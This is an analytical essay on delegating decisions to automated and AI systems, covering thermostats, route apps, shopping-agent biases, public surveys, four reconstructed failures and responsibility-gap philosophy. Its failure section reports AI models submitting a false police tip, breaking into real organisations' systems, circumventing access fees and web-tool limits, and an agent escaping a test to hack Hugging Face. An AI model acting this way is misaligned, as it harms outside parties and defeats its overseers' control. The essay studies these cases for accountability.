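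The 50 percent figure is a warning about homes with electric heating. Zhang told Utility Dive that overloads were not yet a problem, because heat pumps were still relatively rare, but expected them to become one as more homes installed heat pumps. Slashdot, citing the same announcement, reported that about 40 percent of American homes already had smart thermostats in 2021.

Householders may not be gaining much in return. Manufacturers claim savings of up to 26 percent on heating and cooling bills, Quaglia reports, while the US Environmental Protection Agency estimates about 8 percent, or $50 a year. Householders can look for that $50 on their bills, but they pay for higher peak demand only indirectly, through what everyone pays for power stations and cables.

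The remedy can be simple if someone can see all the homes at once. For example, a manufacturer could vary the default start time slightly from house to house. In the British trial described earlier, OVO reduced early-evening demand by adjusting heat pumps centrally. Central control can therefore create or remove a peak without the households knowing.

### Navigation apps and local streets

Drivers who follow the fastest route can also slow each other down. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports that 81 percent of American adults in a late 2024 Gallup survey had used a navigation app or website in the past week. At that level of use, an app's recommendations can change the traffic they are based on.

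A small model shows how. Suppose 3,000 people drive from a suburb to a city each morning by one of two routes. Each route crosses one narrow bridge, which takes n/100 minutes when n cars use it, and follows a wide road, which always takes 35 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so everyone spends 15 minutes on a bridge and 35 on a wide road, 50 in all. A residential street connects the two bridges in 3 minutes, but only the app knows about it. A driver who uses it crosses both bridges and avoids the wide roads altogether. If a share s of drivers follow the app, the journeys take

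app users: 33 + 30s minutes

other drivers: 50 + 15s minutes

| Share using the app | App users | Other drivers | Average | Cars on the residential street |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | – | 50 min | 50 min | 0 |
| 10% | 36 min | 51.5 min | 50 min | 300 |
| 50% | 48 min | 57.5 min | 52.8 min | 1,500 |
| 100% | 63 min | – | 63 min | 3,000 |

The app's advice is correct every time. Even when everyone follows it, a driver who went back to a wide road would need 65 minutes instead of 63. Yet everyone now takes 13 minutes longer than if nobody had known about the street. This is a version of *Braess's paradox*, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. A driver can see that the app has saved two minutes, but cannot see that the journey would have taken 50 minutes if nobody had known about the street.

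At 10 percent adoption, the average journey takes almost exactly as long as before. A city that monitored only average journey times would miss the 300 extra cars passing people's homes. Residents would notice the cars without knowing what had caused the increase.

A route app's effect on traffic depends heavily on the layout of the roads. In a town where most drivers crowd onto one road out of habit, an app could spread them out and shorten everyone's journey. To measure the effect on a real street, researchers would need traffic counts from before and after the app began recommending it, and from similar streets that it did not recommend. Otherwise they might blame the app for traffic caused by a new housing estate or nearby roadworks.

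### What shopping agents choose

People who let an AI agent shop for them can also follow a shared bias without noticing it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports randomised trials in a simulated online shop. The researchers shuffled product positions at random, so better products were no more likely to appear near the top. They also labelled some products as sponsored, endorsed or scarce, and varied prices, average ratings and numbers of reviews.

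A product's position in the listing still made a large difference. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) found that Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose products from the top half of the listing 77 percent of the time. An agent that ignored position would have chosen from each half equally often. The models also differed widely in which positions they favoured, so two shoppers with the same request could get different products because they used different agents. All three models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

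Sellers can take advantage of these habits. In another test, the researchers asked a second AI agent to rewrite a product's description using data on competitors' sales. Some products then gained a substantially larger market share. Rewriting a description doesn't improve the product, although a clearer one might help an agent recognise a product that suits the buyer.

These trials measured what the agents chose, not whether buyers could tell why. A buyer who receives a plausible stapler has little reason to suspect that its position on the page determined the choice. The agent's explanation may be unreliable, so a buyer could learn more by giving the agent the same products several times in different orders, but few people would do this for such a small purchase. If the choice kept changing, position would be a likely cause, though some agents also vary their answers at random.

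Human shoppers have biases too, and many also favour what they see first, but their habits vary and change gradually. If millions of people relied on one model, an update could move sales from one group of sellers to another overnight, even if neither the products nor what buyers wanted had changed. A seller would see its orders fall, but each buyer would see only their own purchase, which would still look reasonable.

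### How many people recognise AI in what they use

Gallup surveyed nearly 4,000 American adults between 26 November and 4 December 2024. It defined AI as computer systems that can do tasks that normally require human intelligence, and asked whether people had used a product with AI in the past seven days. Thirty-six percent said yes, 50 percent said no and 14 percent weren't sure. When Gallup then listed six kinds of product, including weather forecasts, streaming services and navigation apps, 99 percent said they had used at least one in the past week.

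Gallup concluded that 64 percent of Americans don't realise they use AI. That figure combines people who gave the wrong answer with those who said they didn't know. It also counts everyone who said yes as aware, although someone might have been thinking of a chatbot without realising that a navigation app uses AI too.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested recognition of AI in everyday products more directly in December 2022. Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023), in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, gave 11,004 adults six multiple-choice questions, each with one product that used AI, three that didn't and a "not sure" option. People recognised fitness trackers most often (68 percent) and email spam filters least often (51 percent). They got 3.7 questions right on average, while someone who guessed every time would average 1.5. Thirty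 percent got all six right, but the share was 53 percent among people with a postgraduate degree and 14 percent among those with no more than a high-school diploma.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 36 percent of adults think they interact with AI at least several times a day, up from 27 percent in December 2022. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. The question began "Just your impression", so the rise may reflect greater use, greater awareness or both. When asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 percent named chatbots, the most common answer, and fewer than half a percent named AI agents.

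Pew also asked adults whether they had a thermostat that uses AI to learn a home's heating and cooling patterns and adjust the temperature itself. Eleven percent said they did, whereas 40 percent of homes had smart thermostats in 2021, according to Cornell's announcement. Some of the gap must come from definitions, since a thermostat can be called "smart" because it connects to a phone, even if it doesn't learn anything. But some owners may also not know that their thermostat adjusts itself. Pew's figures can't separate the two explanations, because nobody checked which models respondents had.

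### How much control people want

In August 2024 and June 2025, Pew asked Americans how much control they think they have over whether AI plays a part in their lives. It also asked whether they are comfortable with the control they have over how AI is used or would like more. The June survey covered 5,023 adults. Pew Research Center (2025) published the answers for both years.

| Question | Answer | August 2024 | June 2025 |
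|---|---|---:|---:|
| Control over whether AI is used | A great deal or quite a bit | 14% | 13% |
| | Some | 27% | 30% |
| | Not too much or none | 59% | 57% |
| Control over how AI is used | Would like more | 55% | 61% |
| | Comfortable with present amount | 19% | 17% |
| | Not sure | 26% | 21% |

Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, report a six-point rise in the share of people who want more control. Most of that rise matches a fall in the share who were unsure, so people may have been making up their minds more than changing them, although the surveys didn't follow the same individuals. Ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to be the only reason people feel they have little control, since few AI experts said they had much control either, according to Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (2025).

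Answers to the second question don't show what kind of control people want. One person might want an off switch, another might want to approve each purchase, and a third might want companies to say when they use AI. These would affect people's understanding very differently. For example, the owner of an off switch would learn nothing from it about what the machine had been doing.

People are more willing to accept help from AI than to let it make important decisions. In the June 2025 survey, 73 percent would let AI assist with daily tasks at least a little, but only 13 percent thought they would ever trust it to make important decisions for them. Fifty-four percent thought they never would, down from 63 percent a year earlier, and the share who weren't sure rose from 23 to 33 percent. Half were very or extremely concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own. Pew surveyed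 5,273 adults in October 2026, and Gottfried, Anderson and Park (2026) report in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* that more of them worried that AI was moving too fast.

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University poll from May 2026 in which 39 percent of chatbot users said they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves. This is evidence that people are worried, but not that they reason less well than before. Surveys of this kind can also disagree about how many people use AI. The Elon poll found that 65 percent of adults had used a language model in the past week, but only 49 percent told Pew three months earlier that they ever used a chatbot.

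### Why awareness isn't understanding

None of these surveys included questions about why a system made a decision, what followed from it or what would have happened otherwise. Someone could get all six of Pew's questions right by learning a list of products, and still have no idea why their thermostat started the heating at five in the morning. People might also get the thermostat question wrong because they don't call it AI, even if they know from experience how it behaves.

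Asking people how well they understand a device wouldn't show how well they actually do, because people can be confident and wrong, as they were in the puzzle experiments. The surveys also have no comparison group, so even if knowledge declined from one year to the next, they couldn't show that delegation was the cause.

A better survey would ask owners why their heating came on when it did and what it would do if the night were five degrees colder, then compare their answers with the thermostat's log and a test of its schedule. Researchers could ask the same questions of people who set their heating by hand. This would measure what people know about their own home, but even an owner who answered every question correctly might not know that hundreds of neighbours' heating had started in the same minute. The owner would need data from the electricity company to learn that.

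## Four failures reconstructed

After a failure, investigators can go through records that nobody had time or reason to read while the system was running. They have done so for a false murder tip that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police, robotaxis that stopped in the street during a power cut, the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, and a Dutch benefits scandal that ruined thousands of families. The questions for each case are what people had delegated, what they could see at the time, how long they took to notice the failure, how the cause was established, and who answered for it. The blackout involved conventional automatic equipment rather than AI, and a risk-scoring model was only part of what went wrong in the Netherlands.

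### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page came from PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site that collects tips about open homicide cases. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026), the model had instructions not to enter personal data, create accounts, make purchases or submit anything destructive. None of these bans covered forms in general. The model filled in the tip form, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and asked the police to get in touch.

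Anthropic had delegated a great deal of discretion to the model, which chose both the task and how to do it. Anthropic and the police each held part of the evidence. Anthropic had a transcript of the run, which nobody had examined for this problem, and the police had the tip but didn't know where it came from. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's records showed the tip marked as spam and that it never reached officers, so a spam filter limited the harm before anyone knew there was a problem.

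Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days.

Anthropic had started searching its transcripts in July for a more serious problem, after its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, and it found three break-ins. The search left out some transcripts of other runs with internet access. Staff noticed this in August while gathering material to share with METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth break-in from January.

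The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years, so Anthropic had little choice but to use AI, despite the risk of shared blind spots. The wider search found no other incident as serious as the four break-ins, but even a thorough search for break-ins can reveal little about other kinds of mistakes. Anthropic published the result nearly three weeks before it found the false tip, which it considers much less serious.

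The people running the cybersecurity tests had also misunderstood their setup. They told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anyone who shared their belief could have read a transcript and mistaken an attack on a real organisation for part of the exercise.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't finish a task as instructed, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Ambiguous instructions seem to explain the Philadelphia tip better, because there is no report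 that anything was blocking the model. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, Anthropic thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of the failures, but accepts that people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

Anthropic answered for the incidents in that it investigated them, published an account, notified the agencies concerned and briefed the White House. It also changed its training and cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until further notice. But it withheld the organisations' names and some details, at their request and to protect their systems. Outsiders can confirm that the police received a tip, but they rely on Anthropic's account of what caused it and its judgement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

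### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, delegates the driving to software that treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. But sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm its decision before it moves.

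Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirms that these requests piled up. The company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests. Staff fell behind, and the cars that waited too long for an answer added to the congestion.

This can happen quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and usually receive five. If an outage raises the number to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes. The queue would eventually grow more slowly because stopped cars send no more requests, but by then some of them may be blocking junctions. Twice as many staff could keep up, but on an ordinary day they would be busy only an eighth of the time.

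Asking a person about difficult cases is a sensible form of oversight when they arise separately, but a power cut makes hundreds of junctions difficult at once. In the theories of review capacity discussed earlier, overloaded reviewers approve decisions they haven't properly examined. Waymo's cars waited for an answer instead, so the overload caused delays that anyone in the street could see.

The reason for the delays was less obvious. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, and a caption says one car was "unable to detect traffic lights". According to Waymo, the software could handle dark signals, but some cars were waiting for confirmation. A passer-by looking at a stopped car could not have told which explanation was correct.

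Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It had resumed normal service by Sunday evening, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and it published its explanation on Tuesday. Hoodline (2025) reports that city officials had sharply criticised the stalled cars. Waymo acknowledged that it had contributed to the congestion but attributed the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. This explanation is plausible, since human drivers also had to negotiate junctions without lights, but Waymo has an interest in giving it.

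Waymo's account leaves out how many cars stalled, how many requests they sent and how long they waited. Without those figures, the 7,000 successful crossings can't show how well the system coped. The failure rate would have been about 1 percent if 70 other attempts had ended in a long wait, and about 9 percent if 700 had.

The company responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests to remote staff, but they would then see fewer of the situations in which the software is unsure. To judge whether the change is safe, an outsider would want to know how often staff had told a car not to go. The check added little except delay if they almost always said yes, but if they often said no, the cars now have to recognise those dangers themselves.

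### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports that restoring it took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Engineers had long ago given automatic protective devices the decision to disconnect a generator at dangerously high voltage, because high voltage can destroy equipment before a person has time to react. Each device measures the voltage at its own location and disconnects the generator whenever that voltage passes a set limit.

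Voltage on a grid depends partly on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering usable energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power pulls the voltage down. Lightly loaded power lines tend to push it up. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides from the association of European grid operators, gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
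|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco have disconnected |

When generators that had been absorbing reactive power disconnected, the voltage rose, which caused more generators to disconnect. An automatic emergency system then cut off customers to balance supply and demand, but this couldn't stop a blackout caused by excessive voltage. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

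A device could follow its settings correctly and still make the whole grid less stable. The panel also found that many settings departed from the applicable requirements or didn't suit the system's needs. Spain allowed its main network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, so the voltage could rise only a little further before generators began to disconnect.

Many of Spain's wind and solar plants could not help control the voltage, because they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output:

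Q = kP

Here P is the plant's useful output, Q is the reactive power it absorbs and k is fixed. A plant that absorbs 10 units at full output will absorb only 6 if its output falls to 60 percent, even if the voltage is rising and it should be absorbing more. Conventional power stations were supposed to adjust how much they absorbed, but some did not absorb as much as required. The rules did not specify how quickly they should respond and imposed no financial penalty for falling short.

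Control-room staff could also connect *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power, but only by hand. At 12:32 about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff had no time to connect the rest. Automatic switching might have helped, so the blackout isn't a simple case of people delegating too much.

The staff knew there was trouble and were acting on it. Voltage had been varying noticeably since 10:30. They had followed an agreed French and Spanish procedure to calm *oscillations*, in which power and voltage swing repeatedly across the grid. The procedure worked but also raised the voltage, though not beyond the permitted range. During the oscillations, they had also disconnected some reactors to raise the voltage, which was then too low. These were reasonable responses to what they could see, but they left the grid with less protection against high voltage.

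Reconstructing those 24 seconds took nearly eleven months. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* records that ENTSO-E set up an expert panel on 12 May 2025. The panel published a factual report on 3 October and its final report on 20 March 2026, after 16 meetings. Its 49 members included people from the Spanish and Portuguese grid operators, but its leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not affected.

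The panel had more trouble getting data than investigators of a single machine normally would. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that Portuguese and French companies supplied their data on time, but several Spanish distributors and generating companies did not. Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal* says the delays put the panel behind its original timetable. Some of the Spanish data was still missing when the factual report came out.

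Some of the information may never have existed. According to pv magazine, distributors had no actual production data for generators below one megawatt, most of them rooftop solar panels, and several owners of larger plants said they had no fault records. Two makers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, voluntarily supplied combined figures. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it could not establish why some generators had disconnected because fault recordings were missing. According to Digital Substation, the oscillations could not be fully reconstructed either, because the grid had too few synchronised measuring units, which take precisely timed readings in different places.

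These gaps mattered because the trouble began with changes that were small for a national grid. According to the factual report, the grid lost 208 megawatts of generation and net demand rose by about 317 megawatts before the main disconnections, for reasons the panel did not yet know. When rooftop solar panels switch off, the homes beneath them draw more power from the grid, and an operator can't tell from total demand alone whether this has happened or people have turned on more appliances. The panel later included the loss of small generators among the causes, citing reports from one inverter company.

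Independent researchers had even less data. Lara, Kroposki and colleagues note in *April 28th 2025 Iberian Blackout* that the operators' official measurements weren't available to the public or to researchers. For their analysis, they used frequency readings from around Europe and voltage readings from Portugal and Italy.

The panel found no single cause and left liability to national authorities. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, denied wrongdoing after the final report, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). In the same article, ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, blamed voltage control and not renewable energy itself. With so many contributing factors, a company can accept the panel's account of the physics and still argue that someone else should have prevented the blackout.

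### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare allowance in advance, based on their expected income and costs, and the tax authority later corrects the amount. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials weren't told why the model had given an application a high score.

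The tax authority's AI model helped choose whom to check, but it didn't determine how much money the authority would demand or whether officials would treat a mistake as fraud. *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide*, by Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, therefore oversimplifies when it says the authority's reliance on "a flawed AI system" harmed about 40,000 families.

Parents who couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's allowance. Suppose a family received €10,000 but could not document €500 of its own contribution. A proportionate correction might have cost it a few hundred euros, but under the all-or-nothing approach it owed the full €10,000. Even a perfectly accurate model would have exposed the family to this debt, because it had made an error.

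Officials also acted on suspicions that didn't come from the risk scores. In 2014 they suspected fraud at a childcare agency in Eindhoven and stopped the allowances of about 300 families who used it, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong. They could also label parents deliberately or grossly negligent, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans. Judges could have softened the all-or-nothing approach, but the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019.

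The families knew something was wrong as soon as the payments stopped or the demands arrived. They often couldn't find out what they were supposed to have done, and some who requested their files in 2019 received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out. An office that measured its success by the money it recovered would have had little reason to notice wrongful demands, because they brought in money just as justified ones did.

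The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven families in August 2017, about three years after their payments had stopped. Journalists and two persistent members of parliament uncovered much of what followed. In December 2020, when the families had waited more than six years, a parliamentary inquiry reported that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and criticised ministers, parliament and judges as well as tax officials. The Dutch data-protection authority had already found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

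The government resigned on 15 January 2021 but stayed on as a caretaker. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and led the next government. The state had promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, but tens of thousands applied and many waited years for a decision. Public prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, and the data-protection authority later fined it €2.75 million. In 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry also found failures across government, parliament and the courts, and warned that something similar could happen again.

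### How the cases compare

| | False police tip | Robotaxis | Iberian blackout | Dutch benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What people delegated** | Inventing and performing tasks on web pages | Driving, with occasional human confirmation | Disconnecting generators at high voltage | Selecting applications for checks |
| **What people could see** | Police had an unexplained tip; Anthropic had an unexamined transcript | Stopped cars, but not why they had stopped | Varying voltage, but little about small generators | Officials saw scores without reasons; families saw demands they couldn't understand |
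| **Time to detection** | 72 days | Same day | Seconds | Families knew at once; the ombudsman reported after about three years |
| **How the cause was established** | Anthropic searched its own transcripts | Waymo reviewed the event and explained it in three days | A 49-member panel took nearly eleven months | Journalists, watchdogs and parliament investigated for years |
| **Who answered** | Anthropic | Waymo | The panel assigned no liability | The government resigned and the state paid compensation |

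People noticed the blackout immediately because it turned off their lights, although its cause was the hardest of the four to work out technically. The false tip was far simpler, and Anthropic had a transcript from the first day, but neither the company nor the police noticed anything wrong for more than two months. How soon people notice a failure therefore seems to depend less on the system's complexity than on whether the harm reaches someone who will recognise it.

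The Dutch families recognised the harm, but for years the people who could have stopped it didn't listen. An official with the authority to reconsider a demand would have helped them more than better records. In San Francisco, by contrast, Waymo could see the problem and withdraw the cars within hours. It controlled the whole fleet and lost business while the cars stood still, whereas the tax authority had no comparable reason to hurry.

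Delegation could have caused a loss of understanding in only two of these four failures. Dutch officials received scores without reasons, and Anthropic didn't know what its model had done. But Spain's operators were actively managing the grid, and they lacked data about thousands of small generators that they had never controlled by hand. Waymo's staff were meant to help with uncertain decisions but couldn't answer fast enough.

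### Why four cases can't give a failure rate

All four cases attracted attention because something went wrong. The 472-page report exists because the voltage went outside its limits, and Waymo might never have published its count of dark signals if its cars hadn't blocked traffic. Incident reports, like users' Reddit posts about agents, are therefore a poor guide to how often failures occur.

They can also make machines look worse than people. Suppose 1,000 automated systems have 10 serious failures a year between them, and 1,000 human-run systems also have 10. If newspapers report eight of the automated failures, because they are unusual, but only two of the human ones, readers will think automation fails four times as often. If automated failures are harder to notice, the bias can make machines look better than people instead.

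The number of known incidents also depends on how hard anyone looks. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it went back for transcripts it had missed, and it found the false tip after months of further review. A company that never searched its transcripts might report no incidents, and its record would then look better than Anthropic's even if its models behaved worse.

Human-run systems also fail without anyone noticing. People send false tips to the police, and drivers block junctions when traffic lights fail. Officials stopped the allowances of innocent families in Eindhoven based on their own suspicions. Without the risk model, the tax authority would still have had the all-or-nothing approach, and it might have chosen its targets just as unfairly. To measure the model's effect, researchers would have to compare the share of innocent families among those it selected with the share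 among those officials chose without it.

Hindsight also makes it hard to judge whether the operators should have recognised the danger. The voltage changes that began in Spain at 10:30 look like a warning to anyone who knows that a blackout followed two hours later, but operators may have seen similar changes on other days when nothing happened. The panel could explain how the blackout developed, but judging the operators would also require records of mornings that looked the same and ended normally.

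## Who answers for a delegated decision

*Accountability* is an identifiable party's duty to explain a decision, accept judgement on it and repair any harm it causes. Some philosophers think learning machines can create a *responsibility gap*, where a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. The law can make someone pay even when nobody is to blame, but the victim may still have to prove what the machine did and what that caused.

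### The argument for a responsibility gap

The best-known version of the argument comes from *The responsibility gap*, which Andreas Matthias published in 2004. The paper starts with ordinary machines, which come with manuals describing what they will do. Anyone who uses such a machine as described accepts responsibility for the result. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

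No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. In another example, a robot dog finds that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a child. The argument goes as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
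2. A machine that learns while in use can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control.
3. So neither of them is responsible for harm that results from what the machine has learned.
4. Nobody else had enough control either, so nobody is responsible.

Better engineering wouldn't remove the problem, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias also expects society to keep using such machines, since simpler ones can't do the same work. An agent may act where its creator can't see it, so the creator learns of a fault only much later. Anthropic didn't learn of the false murder tip until 72 days after its model sent it.

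### How much must people foresee?

The first premise is plausible if it means that people must be able to foresee the kind of harm that occurred, but much less plausible if they must foresee the exact event. The owner of an aggressive dog doesn't know whom it will bite, but is still responsible for letting it loose.

Suppose a company sells 10,000 robot dogs, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of injuring a child in a given year. The company can't tell which dogs will do it, but it should expect about ten injuries that year. The chance of no injuries is about one in 22,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045). The company can use these figures to decide whether to slow the dogs down, warn parents or keep them off the market. Matthias dismisses such figures because a statistic is no guarantee against errors, but the company doesn't need a guarantee to make that decision. He concedes in a footnote that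 a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a lift that learns without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate matter.

Many replies to Matthias focus on the earlier choice to deploy the agent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, compare it to the choice to drink before driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, someone who can't control an agent's individual actions can still be responsible for deploying it.

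*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from an internal test of its hacking skills in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions over several days. Nobody had directed them individually, but OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced exploits, reduced its tendency to refuse and relied on containment that failed. Those decisions are enough to make OpenAI answerable, although they don't show that any particular employee deserves blame.

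The second premise is also weaker for many of today's agents than for the lift. Their developers usually finish training the underlying model before customers use it, so the model doesn't change itself during use. It can still be very hard to predict, because it is opaque and has wide discretion. But people can limit what a machine does without predicting each choice, as the building managers and researchers did when they set 83 limits for the cooling program.

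Ignorance doesn't always excuse people either. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) point out that an organisation may remain responsible for something it didn't understand if it had a duty to find out. Without such a duty, a company could escape responsibility by learning as little as possible about its own agents. People do seem to find vague delegation convenient, as the die-roll experiments showed.

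### Shared blame and payment without blame

The last step of the argument does not follow, because several people may each have had some control. The robot dog's designers may have rewarded long battery life without penalising speed, its manufacturer may have skipped tests around children, and a parent may have left it running in a crowded room. None of them controlled the whole outcome, but each could have made the injury less likely.

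Sharing responsibility doesn't always work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. This is arguably a real responsibility gap, because nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility to prevent a disaster. The gap comes from how people divided the work, so better training or a different division of duties could close it.

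Institutions can also make someone pay without blaming them. Under *strict liability*, a company must compensate a victim even if it took reasonable care. Criminal responsibility usually requires more, such as knowledge, intention and the opportunity to act differently. The robot dog's maker might therefore owe the child compensation although none of its staff deserves punishment. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

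Even Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and the radio delay, society bears the cost. Taxes and insurance can spread such costs widely. Losses without blame are therefore not new, and victims can still be compensated.

People can be compensated without learning what happened. The families in the Dutch benefits scandal also wanted to know what officials thought they had done wrong. An insured company might pay every claim and never investigate why its machine keeps hurting people.

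All these replies assume someone can find the deployer. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a program that writes and sells a newsletter, pays its own bills and keeps running after every record of its owner has disappeared. Fagan suggests that whoever first takes control of such a program should own it, and that the government should reward them for taking it if it isn't worth owning. This would give the program a responsible owner from then on, but it wouldn't identify who should pay for harm it had already done.

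### What counts as meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats who wanted to limit autonomous weapons proposed that people keep "meaningful human control" over them. Many supported the principle, but designers had no detailed account of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for it, which they also applied to civilian machines such as self-driving cars.

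The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. For example, the presence of children is a reason not to attack a target. A weapon that tracks this reason would behave differently in two otherwise identical situations:

- if children were present, it would not attack
- if no children were present and the target was lawful, it could attack

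A system can produce good results without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite software trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Someone who looked only at its score would have thought it recognised the animals.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The programmers and commanders fail this condition because each group meets only one of these requirements.

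Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful control if it ran only in a separate lane. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has little control, even though nothing happens until they press it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also expect users to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and they expect designers to make that check possible.

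The conditions identify who should answer, but they don't guarantee good behaviour. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks the commander's reasons, the attack counts as controlled, and the commander is clearly to blame. In civilian uses, people first have to settle whose reasons a machine should track. A heating system that perfectly follows its owner's wish for a warm kitchen at six may not track the grid operator's reasons for spreading out demand.

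Opaque models make it harder, though perhaps not impossible, to trace responsibility for a decision. A manager may be unable to say why an agent chose one supplier but still know that the agent can spend up to €10,000, sometimes misreads contracts and can't cancel an order. Knowing this may be enough for the manager to answer for using the agent, but not to explain a particular choice to the supplier that lost the contract.

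### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people may respond to a responsibility gap by blaming the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

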